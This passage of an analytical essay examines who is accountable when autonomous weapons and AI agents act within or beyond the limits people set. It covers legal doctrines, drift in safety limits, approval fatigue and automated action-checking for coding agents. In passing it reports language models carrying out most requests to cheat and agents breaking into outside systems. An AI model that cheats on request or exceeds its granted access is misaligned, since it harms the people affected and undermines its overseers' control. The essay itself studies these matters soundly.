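Most harm from a badly limited weapon would probably fall in the third or fourth row. The criminal lawyer Marta Bo, who co-wrote the SIPRI study, has examined *dolus eventualis*, a related idea in European legal systems in which a person foresees a harmful result and accepts it. Scholars disagree about whether the Rome Statute includes this idea. If it does, it would cover a user who accepted a high probability of an unlawful attack.

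Even a court that accepted recklessness as a basis for liability would have to decide how much risk is too much. SIPRI asks whether a weapon that misidentifies its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and concludes that nobody can answer this in the abstract.

Suppose a commander knows that each launch of a weapon has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and she orders 300 launches during a campaign. If the launches are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is

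$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$

Before each launch she can truthfully say that she does not expect a mistake, even though she could be almost sure that at least one will happen during the campaign. That near-certainty would not prove that she intended the mistake. Almost any long bombing campaign is nearly certain to harm some civilians, and the law does not treat all such harm as criminal. But it would be good evidence that somebody should have considered tighter limits.

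Written limits can make it easier to prove what a commander knew. SIPRI explains that a legal review of a new weapon can lead to instructions in its manual about where and how to use it. If the manual allows thirty minutes over open country and a commander sets six hours over a town, the difference is evidence of what she knew. But a commander who follows a careless manual has a fairly good defence, because users may assume that the people who worked on the weapon before them did so in good faith.

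### Designers, commanders and operators

The person who activates a weapon rarely chooses all its limits. Engineers write the target profile, testers and lawyers approve it, planners select the area, and an operator may set the time. Quéguiner argues that each link in such a chain has its own level of liability. An intelligence service is liable for unreliable information, while planners who have good information are liable for a wrong decision made through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

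This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but small failures can add up to a disaster without any one of them justifying punishment. Several such failures by people outside the Patriot crew contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003, and the published British summary did not name those people.

States also disagree about how to divide responsibility. SIPRI found that some states describe the use of an autonomous weapon as a decision spread across a network of people, while others say the weapon carries out the intent of a single commander. In the United Nations transcript of the 2026 debate, Britain's delegate warned that focusing too narrowly on responsibility at one point in a weapon's life could leave out important forms of governance.

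The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known that the subordinates were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or punish the subordinates. It is much easier for a prosecutor to prove that a commander should have known about a crime than to prove that the commander intended it.

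Command responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a weapon cannot form criminal intent. If the human operator also lacked that intent, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Some scholars compare the weapon itself to a subordinate, but that fits badly with the principle states have accepted that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

The commander must also have had effective control. Some scholars argue that she keeps effective control over an autonomous weapon if she can monitor it constantly, correct it and abort its mission. If courts required all this, a commander who set limits and then stopped watching would be harder to convict under this doctrine than one who kept watching. The law would then give her a reason not to supervise. Her duties under Article 57 give her a reason to do so, but breaching them is not in itself a war crime.

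It is also unclear whether a person who sees an attack going wrong commits a war crime merely by failing to stop it. States could not agree on a general rule about omissions when they drafted the Rome Statute, but some national laws punish omissions.

SIPRI recommends that states write down in advance who is responsible for which decision, where and when. Investigators could then compare what each person did with what that person was supposed to do. Britain has proposed "an auditable trail of the decision makers" and a record of why they judged the system suitable. Digital logs could make an autonomous weapon easier to investigate than a rifle, but if the software is opaque, investigators may not be able to tell from the log why the weapon fired. SIPRI concludes that states should not deploy a weapon if they could not trace what it does back to people.

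The campaign group Stop Killer Robots takes a stricter view in *Box V* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks, which says that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. Panama's delegate similarly told the September session that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible. This is plausible for individuals, since it seems unfair to punish someone for effects she could not control. It is less convincing for organisations, since Knight Capital paid a fine even though it had lost control of its router.

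### When an organisation pays

A state can be responsible without a court convicting anyone. SIPRI notes that state responsibility covers any breach of the law of armed conflict, including failures to act, and that it suits decisions made by many people. A state might break the law by failing to carry out a required legal review even if no individual committed a crime.

Accountability still requires a breach of the law, and states disagree about malfunctions. The United States holds that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment failure does not in itself violate the law of armed conflict. Switzerland says that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, even when the cause is a malfunction. Investigators also have to distinguish accidents from breaches, and SIPRI reports criticism that they have too often blamed regrettable accidents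 instead of misconduct or systemic problems.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed liability for "war torts" to fill this gap. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Under her proposal, a state would have to pay for certain harms to civilians in war, even without proof that a particular person was at fault. This resembles the British insurance rule for self-driving cars.

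The proposal's main advantage is that victims would not have to reconstruct a decision made by software and a dozen officials. It would also give the state a financial reason to tighten limits. But a rich state might treat compensation as a cost of fighting and leave its limits unchanged, and nobody would have to explain why the limits were so wide. The states most likely to owe money would also have to agree to the scheme.

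The earlier cases suggest that accountability depends heavily on whether a rule names the responsible party beforehand, as American law did for Knight and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving cars. OpenAI, by contrast, has so far answered for the Medicare intrusion only at a parliamentary hearing and in public.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite danger is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company that made it.

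Operators are the usual example, but the person who sets the limits could be in the same position. Suppose a small business buys an AI agent whose settings page has eighty permissions, all switched on, and a box the owner ticks to confirm she has reviewed them. If the agent emails her customers' records to a stranger, the vendor can produce her confirmation. She formally set the limits, but she probably did not understand them and had no practical way to choose better ones.

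According to SIPRI, too much trust in automation, complicated displays and opaque software can hide a weapon's risks from its user, which makes it harder to prove that the user was negligent. Much of the fault may lie with the people who designed the system or trained its users. A signature is therefore weak evidence of responsibility unless the person who signed had the information, time and authority to choose differently.

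### The owner of an AI agent

The owner of an AI agent is more likely to face a claim for money than a criminal charge. One way to think about such claims is through agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. An agent's acts bind the principal, the person who gave the agent authority, if they fall within that authority. Acts beyond it can also bind the principal if the principal led an outsider to believe that the agent had permission.

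Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples tells a human assistant to spend no more than €900 on her trip to Lisbon. He orders €1,400 of tickets from a travel agency that has dealt with him on her behalf for years. She may have to pay the agency, because it knew nothing of the limit and had good reason to trust him. She can then try to recover the extra €500 from the assistant.

Software has no money and nobody can sue it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. If courts nevertheless apply agency law's rules about authority to software, a private €900 limit in the software's instructions would give the researcher little protection against the seller. A limit that the seller can see, such as one in a signed payment mandate under Google's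 AP2 protocol, would protect her better.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that a chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after he had travelled. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Another page of the website gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have trusted that page over the chatbot.

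The outcome of a Singapore case depended on what the person who set a program's parameters had known. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led a trading program to use a fallback price about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the program's owner, B2C2, sued. In 2020 the Court of Appeal decided for B2C2 on the contract claim, finding that the programmer had not known, when he wrote the program or at any time up to the trades, that anyone would trade by mistake.

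B2C2's program followed fixed rules, so its programmer could work out what it would do in a given situation. Someone who gives a language model a broad instruction often can't predict how it will act. A court that looks at what the programmer knew at the time of programming may therefore let the owner of an unpredictable agent off too easily, unless it also asks whether she was careless to use the agent.

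Negligence law asks that question. A person is generally liable if she owed someone a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused foreseeable harm. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A person is careless if she omits a precaution for which

$B < P \times L$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss.

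Suppose the researcher's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of sending a colleague's confidential manuscript to an outsider, and the leak would cost the colleague €20,000. The expected loss is €20 a week. If blocking attachments to outside addresses would prevent the leak and costs the researcher €5 a week in lost time, she ought to block them. Courts rarely have such precise numbers, and many restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. But the comparison shows why, when liability is decided, leaving a permission open is harder to excuse if tightening it would have cost little.

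### How people behave when they instruct a machine

The law can hold people responsible for what they delegate, but they may not feel responsible. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game. Participants in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and received one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

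The first experiment had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the others had to instruct a simple program by writing a rule for each number, choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it, or setting a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The second experiment had 801 participants, and those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the table includes only those.

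| Method | Participants in the two experiments | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 152 and 205 | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | 142 and 104 | About 75% |
| Chose example reports | 150 and 103 | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 153 and 99 | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by moral distance. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get a false report from the machine without spelling out the lie, which they would have to do in a rule such as "if the roll is one, report six". This explanation is plausible, but participants' answers about their moral feelings did not clearly support it, so the evidence for the change in behaviour is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

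The 15 per cent figure may also overstate deliberate cheating. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have appeared honest 14 per cent of the time. The main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead, but that measure would also count a careless choice as cheating. The result for explicit rules does not have this weakness, because participants in that group had to enter a false number to cheat. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall in that group.

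In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. The participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than people. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked machines for slightly more cheating. The way people give instructions therefore seems to matter more than whether they are instructing a machine.

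Across the two games, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. Forbidding the specific form of cheating at the end of the user's prompt reduced cheating most, while general reminders about honesty did less. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may refuse more often. But a person who gives a machine a vague goal should not count on it to object as a human assistant might.

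Other experiments have had mixed results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss. It also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when they interacted with a machine instead of a person. The effect of delegation probably depends on whether the task rewards cheating or cooperation.

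The experiments don't establish who is legally liable. The participants faced no penalty, and a court could hold someone who turned a dial just as liable as someone who wrote a rule. The experiments also tested dishonesty for small gains, while many of the failures in the earlier cases came from carelessness. Still, the results are a reason to make people specify targets, times and amounts instead of a general goal. A person who has to write down what she is permitting is more likely to acknowledge what it means, and she leaves a clearer record.

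### A tractor and a minibus

Suppose a captain signs an order and activates ten loitering munitions against armoured vehicles in a zone of ten square kilometres for two hours. Her last drone survey was the previous afternoon, when the fields were empty, but the harvest began this morning. After ninety minutes, one munition hits a tractor inside the zone.

Enemy jamming cut off another munition's satellite signal twenty minutes after activation. The munition drifted four kilometres past the boundary and hit a minibus in a village. The manufacturer had tested the boundary control only with a working signal, and the army had accepted the weapon on that basis.

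| Question | Tractor, inside the limits | Minibus, outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Did a record identify who set the limits? | Yes, the captain signed the order | Yes, but investigators also need to know who approved the boundary control |
| Did that person know what the limits contained? | Only as of the previous afternoon | Her knowledge of the zone did not help, because the village was outside it |
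| Could that person have set them tighter? | Yes, a thirty-minute limit would have expired before the strike | Not usefully, since the weapon ignored the boundary and struck within thirty minutes |
| Does a rule attach a consequence? | Yes for her state, if a new survey was feasible; for her, discipline is likelier than a criminal conviction | Uncertain, because states disagree about malfunctions |

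The captain bears considerable responsibility in the tractor case, because she chose the duration, she could have checked the fields again, and harvests are predictable. A war-crimes conviction would still be unlikely unless prosecutors could show that she foresaw the danger to farmers and accepted it. Even then, the outcome would depend on which treaty or national law applied.

In the minibus case, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who tested and accepted the boundary control. They could have required the weapon to disable itself when it lost its signal. Compensation without proof of fault would help the victims most here, because they might never learn which engineer or official made the mistake. The captain would bear more responsibility if she had known that the enemy was jamming satellite signals and that nobody had tested the weapon without a signal. She would then have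 had reason to expect that the boundary might fail, and would have had to consider the village before activating the weapon.

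## Why limits widen, and what keeps them in place

Limits on autonomous systems often widen once people are used to them. An officer who has launched munitions with a two-hour limit, always without trouble, may allow three hours next time. Sometimes a wider limit makes sense because the system has proved safer than expected. In other cases, people widen it to save money, keep up with a rival or avoid a nuisance.

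Two questions help to distinguish these cases. Did anyone collect data on how the system behaved under the old limit before widening it? And would a bad enough result have kept the old limit in place? The second question matters because an organisation can collect data and ignore it. If a company announces the launch date before the trial ends, the trial probably won't change much.

| Change | Data from the old limit | Could it have gone the other way? |
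|---|---|---|
| Automated lane keeping, from 60 to 130 km/h | Little time to gather any, as states agreed the change 17 months after the rule took effect | Yes, states had to adopt it |
| Waymo's move onto motorways | Millions of miles, but almost all on city streets | Yes, at least in California, which can suspend permits |
| Five states' exit from the Mine Ban Treaty | Not the reason they gave, which was the threat from Russia | Yes, but it depended on Russia more than on the mines' record |
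| End of American geographic limits on mines, 2025 | Officials were to recommend a permanent policy afterwards | The limit had gone before they reported |

None of these changes fully passes both tests. Waymo's comes closest, but even a large amount of data is useful only if it is relevant to the new conditions.

### Two accounts of drift

Limits can also widen without anyone deciding to widen them. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as a space with boundaries. Managers push workers towards cheaper methods, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the edge of what is safe, though nobody intends it.

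Good safety design can hide this movement. If a system has several safeguards, someone can remove one without visible effect, and other people may keep relying on it. In 2005, Knight Capital moved the counter that stopped its old trading code, and this caused no trouble until 2012. Rasmussen thought many accidents were like this, in that another trigger would have set them off if the first had not.

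His main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The ship's designers, the people who loaded lorries, the managers of passenger numbers and the planners of the timetable each tried to save money or time in their own departments. None of them could see how their choices combined to make the ship unstable.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. They mostly followed the official procedures for accepting risks, which made the problem hard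 to notice.

A run of successes can be very weak evidence of safety. All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last flight returned safely. By the statistical rule used earlier for mine tests, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about 12 per cent per flight.

In Rasmussen's account, the written limit can stay the same while practice moves towards or past it, so an inspector should compare that limit with what people do. In Vaughan's, people revise the standard itself, so the inspector also needs the original standard and the reasons for it.

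Both accounts rely heavily on studies of accidents, which leave out organisations that drifted without an accident or did not drift at all. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports that a computer simulation of the pressures Rasmussen identified reproduces the drift he described. This makes his explanation more credible, but it cannot show how common drift is.

### Two firms that both prefer narrow limits

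Competition can widen limits even when everyone involved understands the danger. Suppose two firms sell AI agents that pay customers' bills. An agent with narrow limits asks before it makes a large payment, while one with wide limits doesn't.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms each earn €10 million a year if both keep narrow limits. If only one widens its limits, it takes €4 million of business from the other because its agent is easier to use. Each firm that widens its limits also causes accidents, which cost it €3 million and its rival another €3 million because customers lose trust in both.

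| | Firm B keeps narrow limits | Firm B widens |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps narrow limits** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 11 |
| **Firm A widens** | A earns 11, B earns 3 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Firm A earns €1 million more by widening its limits, whatever Firm B does. The same is true for B, so both widen and earn €4 million each, when they could have had €10 million.

A common rule changes this if breaking it costs more than €1 million. If a regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine has to be more than €4 million. Liability could also work: if each firm had to compensate the other for its accidents, a firm that widened its limits alone would face €6 million in costs and bring in only €4 million.

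The firms might keep their limits without a regulator if they expect to compete for many years. A firm that widened its limits would gain €1 million in the first year, but if its rival then did the same, it would earn €6 million less than before in every later year. The threat of losing that money can deter a firm only if each firm can see the other's limits.

The rule also needs a way to change. Suppose better software later prevents the accidents, and wide limits bring each firm €2 million from new customers. Each would then earn €12 million with wide limits, and an outdated rule would cost it €2 million a year.

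Two armies can face the same choice if faster weapons give an advantage but also make accidents and unintended escalation more likely. Their problem is harder because no regulator can fine them, and they cannot easily check each other's software. A drone that needs a person's approval to strike can look identical to one that doesn't.

### What users of AI agents do with experience

The best data on how limits change in everyday use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default it used to ask users to approve each action, but they could switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

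Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the next time it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have moved from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but users were not necessarily checking for safety when they interrupted. Their most common reason was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, and the next was that it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published in February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may reflect who keeps using the product that heavily, rather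 than how people change with experience.

Uninterrupted working time grew only for the longest turns. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and choice of tasks mattered as well as the models' abilities.

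Independent research is less reassuring about why people approve agents' actions. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically. Some users accepted that risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

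People seem to want limits on agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In 59 per cent of the answers, they asked for agents whose actions they could restrict, observe or undo. One developer wanted to decide exactly what an agent could change or delete, without having to supervise every action.

### A new default, tested first

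In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code to approve each action. A separate program now checks the actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If the agent cannot make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

This change had more evidence behind it than most. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

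| Who blocked the dangerous command | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and the program | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only the program | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

Keeping the human review as well would have caught only six more commands. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The warnings about frequent renewal lacked this kind of evidence on approval fatigue. The evidence is limited, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

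Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who adopted the automatic check completed about 25 per cent more pieces of work. It did not say beforehand what result would have made it keep the old default, though a check that missed more commands than people did would have been hard to defend.

Although the new default widens the old limit, some users now have tighter limits than before because it ignores the broadest of the permission rules they had written. Many users' rules had allowed practically any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions had started with permission checks switched off.

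In October, Anthropic announced that it would make automatic checking the default in most of its other Claude apps. The published data cover only Claude Code. An agent that handles email or documents may do harm in other ways, so the evidence for extending the default to these apps is weaker.

### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the pressure to widen limits comes largely from jamming. A pilot who steers an attack drone by video can lose control when jamming cuts the radio link, often just before the drone reaches its target. One remedy is software that keeps the drone on course towards a target the pilot has already picked.

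A drone like this is only partly autonomous. The pilot still selects the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon system as defined here, although nobody can call off the strike once the link is lost. In February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called partially autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine" vital to the defence of democracy (*Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*).

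The next step would be a drone that searches for targets and chooses one itself. Evidence of this needs more careful checking, because manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate. A demonstration can show that a drone can pick a target, but not that soldiers use the function in combat. Video of a strike rarely shows whether the pilot or the software chose the target.

A decision to widen the limit on targets should depend on whether drones hit the wrong things, but war produces much less data on this than on whether they hit their targets. More autonomy is one answer to jamming, but both sides also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's signals and is immune to radio jamming. The cable restricts the drone's range and can snag, but it lets the pilot keep supervising it.

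### Anthropic and the US defence department

AI companies can also limit how customers use their models. Anthropic supplied the US defence department with a version of Claude on the condition that the department would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this limit was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the department used the model.

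In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from defence work.

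The department mainly argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations its armed forces carry out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power". Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic had suggested the department could call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. After an Anthropic executive questioned how a contractor had used Claude in a military operation, Michael also worried that the company might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said this reflected a misunderstanding.

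The argument about authority is serious. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander who has to call a supplier during an operation has a real problem. Autonomous weapons would also still have had limits without the contract term, because the department's own directive requires testing and restrictions on time and area.

Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance laws were written without AI's capabilities in mind. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to help make them more reliable. Anthropic could therefore have widened its limit on weapons given evidence that the systems were reliable enough. The department's demand for "all lawful uses" did not depend on how reliable the model was.

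The courts disagreed. On 27 August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different law. The majority held that the law covers a risk to the supply of software whatever the supplier's motives, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. It also found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

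In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

The dispute resembles the example of the two firms, except that here the customer rewarded wider limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as theatre in a memo to his staff. The California order does not settle who was right.

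The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label. Seventeen former national security officials similarly argued in October that developers will hesitate to set safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to exclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

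### A promise to pause

Anthropic also loosened a limit on itself that February. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

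The case for the change is that a company that pauses alone may achieve little. If its rivals carry on, it loses influence and income, and less careful developers may take the lead. In the example of the two firms, a firm that keeps its limits narrow while its rival widens theirs gets the worst result, €3 million.

The argument against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when a developer has the most to lose by pausing. A promise that lapses whenever a competitor is close will usually not apply in a race. Rivals also lose a reason to hold back if they expect Anthropic to carry on. The stated condition concerns competitors' progress, not evidence that the models have become safer, so the change does poorly on the test of data.

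The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which may help outsiders judge the company's decisions. The company can still choose to pause, and it did halt some training after its agents broke into outside systems. But it now has to make that choice each time under commercial pressure, which the promise was supposed to prevent.

### What holds limits in place

Rasmussen doubted that the common remedies of larger safety margins and safety campaigns would prevent drift. People tend to use up a larger margin, and a campaign works only while it continues, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops. He put more hope in identifying the boundary, making it visible to the people near it and letting them practise dealing with it. An owner who can see that an agent has spent €180 of its €200 budget is better placed than one who learns of the limit only when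 the agent stops.

Regulators can hold a limit in place if companies need their approval to widen it, because a company then has to convince someone who does not share its profits. This protection is weaker if the company can move to a place with looser rules. Regulators can also tighten a limit, as when the rules for automated lane keeping restricted routine lane changes after 2025.

Insurers might do the same by charging more for wider limits, as liability did in the example of the two firms, but they face competition too. Rasmussen's analysis of shipping accidents found that in the depressed market of the 1980s, competition had neutralised both the insurers and the national authorities. An insurer that insists on strict limits may lose the customer to one that doesn't. Compulsory insurance would not solve this by itself, because the owner could still shop around for the least demanding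 policy.

Organizations often tighten limits quickly after an incident. Citigroup cut its limit per stock to an eighth of its former size after the 2022 sale, and OpenAI paused some training after the intrusion at Hugging Face. But these changes come only after harm or a near miss, and the new limit usually addresses only the last accident, as happened at Knight after its 2011 loss.

Numerical limits in treaties have been fairly durable. The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty are still bound by the percentages in Amended Protocol II, and a state that wants to exceed them must break a clear rule or openly leave the protocol. States can stretch the meaning of a word like "appropriate" more easily than they can exceed a figure unnoticed. But they tend to agree to figures they can already meet, and they can still withdraw when they feel most threatened.

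Physical design can be harder to undo than a policy, which is partly why the self-destruct timers in American mines have outlasted several changes of government. Software limits rarely have this advantage. The owner of an AI agent can usually remove a spending cap in seconds, so the cap will last longer if a second person has to approve the change and record the reason.
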